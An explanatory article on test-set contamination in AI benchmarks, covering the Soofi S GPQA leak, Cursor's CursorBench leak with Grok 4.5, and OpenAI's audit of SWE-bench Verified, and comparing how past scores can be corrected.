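The strength of a score as evidence also depends on what it is supposed to measure. A high MBPP score is good evidence that a model can write short Python functions, however it learned to, but weaker evidence of general reasoning, because the model may fail on less familiar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow" if it extends to other items in the same test but not to related tests. They recommend reporting a second test from the same field on which the model scores well above chance.

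The study's tests on second benchmarks don't establish that the gains were shallow. Training on MuSR duplicates raised the MuSR score by 20 points, while the score on another set of mysteries stayed flat. But Olmo 3 scored only 28% on that set, where guessing would score 24%, so an improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. ZebraLogic, which consists of logic puzzles, was paired with a test of science questions. The best-matched pair was MBPP and HumanEval, which both test coding. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like ordinary learning.

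The researchers raise the objection that developers may want models to have practised every common task. They reply that developers who want this should say so, because a test score normally implies that the problems are new to the model. They also warn against reading their results as proof that progress on benchmarks is an illusion.

### A mislabelled test and the GPQA scores of Soofi S

A case from July 2026 was clearly a leak, judged by where the questions came from. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model from a German research consortium. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues added QA-base late in training, a dataset meant to contain reworded questions from the training sets of 25 benchmarks. It also contained reworded questions from the GPQA test, including GPQA-Diamond, in English and in German machine translation.

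GPQA has no training set. Its publishers released all the questions in one part, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default, and the team's program selected data by that label. People outside the project noticed the questions in the published dataset soon after its release. The team then checked the rest of QA-base and found that the program had included questions from three other tests in the same way. The team had not used any of those three to evaluate the model.

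The team had been watching the scores during training and saw nothing unusual. During that late stage, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Over the same period, scores rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 on the science and technology questions in MMLU, so the 11.1-point gain on GPQA-Diamond didn't stand out.

Nobody knows how much of that gain was inflation, but Soofi S can be compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. It led by only 1.1 points on MMLU's science and technology questions and was 0.2 points behind on MMLU-Pro. Much of the GPQA lead may therefore have come from the leak, but GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the difference has a standard error of up to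 about 5 points.

The program had taken in the whole GPQA test, so the team had no clean subset to use. It removed GPQA-Diamond from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models it had compared. It also withdrew a group of held-out tests that included GPQA. As a result, the English average for Soofi S rose from 70.1 to 77.3 and the German one from 79.1 to 85.3, although the model hadn't changed. The new averages are fair for comparing the 16 models with each other, but they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

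For future models, Droste and colleagues will check each dataset against a list of approved parts, based on how its creators originally published it. This addresses the cause of the mistake. They will also search the training data for n-grams from their tests, but this would probably have missed most of these reworded and translated questions. The Decoder reports that a separate evaluation on withheld questions confirmed the model's results. Ellamind, which ran that evaluation, belongs to the consortium, so the check wasn't independent.

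### Cursor's footnote on Grok 4.5

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. SpaceXAI had trained the model jointly with the coding-tool company Cursor. Cursor has its own test, CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as a set of ambiguous, multi-file tasks taken from real Cursor sessions.

A footnote to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model has an advantage on CursorBench because its training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code. The company calls the exact impact "unclear". It left CursorBench out of the announcement, removed the code from the data for future models and began a larger update of the test. But a caption on Cursor's product page for Grok 4.5 lists CursorBench among the charted results, so someone who reads only that page could miss the warning.

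The snapshot presumably helps because some of the tasks concern that code. If so, this is a leak of source material, like the published case reports behind the private genomics test, and searching for the tasks' wording might not find it. Cursor could have dropped the tasks about its own code and published its score on the rest and the number removed, which would have told readers more than the footnote. Outsiders could not have discovered this leak, but they found the GPQA questions quickly because the dataset behind Soofi S was open.

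By the time it released Grok 4.7, Cursor was reporting results on CursorBench 4.1, where that model scored 48.6%.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks and leaked solutions as the reasons.

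OpenAI looked for faulty tasks among the 138 (27.6% of the 500) that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the automatic checks required details that a correct solution doesn't need, such as a particular function name that doesn't appear in the task. In 18.8%, the checks covered features that the task didn't specify. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

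The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, so it isn't an estimate for the whole test. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

OpenAI looked for leaked solutions by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given each task and its reference solution, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. One language model graded the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the reference solution or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

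The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't give, a model working only from the description will usually fail, but one that remembers the real project's code can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter that the description didn't require and the software version that introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score improved in six months.

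This is good evidence that leaks affected some results, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many tasks leaked or how much any model's score rose, and it doesn't offer a corrected score. OpenAI could have dropped the 82 faulty tasks, but that would have left little room to tell the best models apart. A model that had solved 405 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the faulty ones, would score 374 out of 418, or 89.5%. The remaining tasks also come from the same public software projects, so many of their solutions may have leaked too.

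OpenAI now recommends the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a newer test of the same kind. OpenAI also found leaks there using its questioning method, but they were rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

### What each response does to past scores

**Dropping items** preserves the most if someone re-scores the older models on the same items; otherwise a ranking can reverse. The leak must also affect only some items, and a search must be able to find it. GPQA met neither condition in the Soofi S case, where the leak covered the whole test. The MuSR experiment shows that even removing the right items can leave scores just as inflated.

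**A footnote** leaves every past score in place and warns readers about one model. This is enough if the footnote gives the size of the effect, or at least an upper limit. Cursor's footnote gives neither, so readers can't rank Grok 4.5 against earlier models on CursorBench and can only disregard its score.

**Dropping the test** ends a series of scores. Earlier results remain as comparable with each other as they were before, but new models have no score to compare with them. Any average that included the test also changes, as it did for Soofi S, and developers have to recalculate it for every model. Dropping GPQA was the right choice, because the team had no usable score to report. The case for dropping SWE-bench Verified is less clear, because the test could still reveal large differences between models. A final round of scores on both the old and the new test would have helped readers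 follow the change.

You can't use a new test to compare new models with older ones until someone runs the older models on it. A formula for converting old scores to new ones won't work, because leaks inflated different models' old scores by different amounts. Older models become harder to run once their developers withdraw them, so the best time to test them is when the new test comes out.

Yang and colleagues called for fresh exams that developers use only once, but such an exam can compare only the models that exist when it is given. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* points out that constantly updated tests make it hard to track progress over time and that private tests make independent checks harder. It proposes publishing each question only as the intermediate numbers a model computes while reading it. Another model could use these numbers to answer the question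 but could not learn from them, so one test would stay usable for years. However, the numbers would have to be translated into each new model's own format, and a low score might reflect a poor translation.

A simpler measure is to label changes to a test clearly. Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents, now uses version numbers with three parts. A change to the first part means developers must rerun their models, a change to the second means they can regrade saved answers, and a change to the third leaves old scores valid. Version 4.0 gave agents different computing resources and removed tasks that had become too easy, so older scores don't apply to it.
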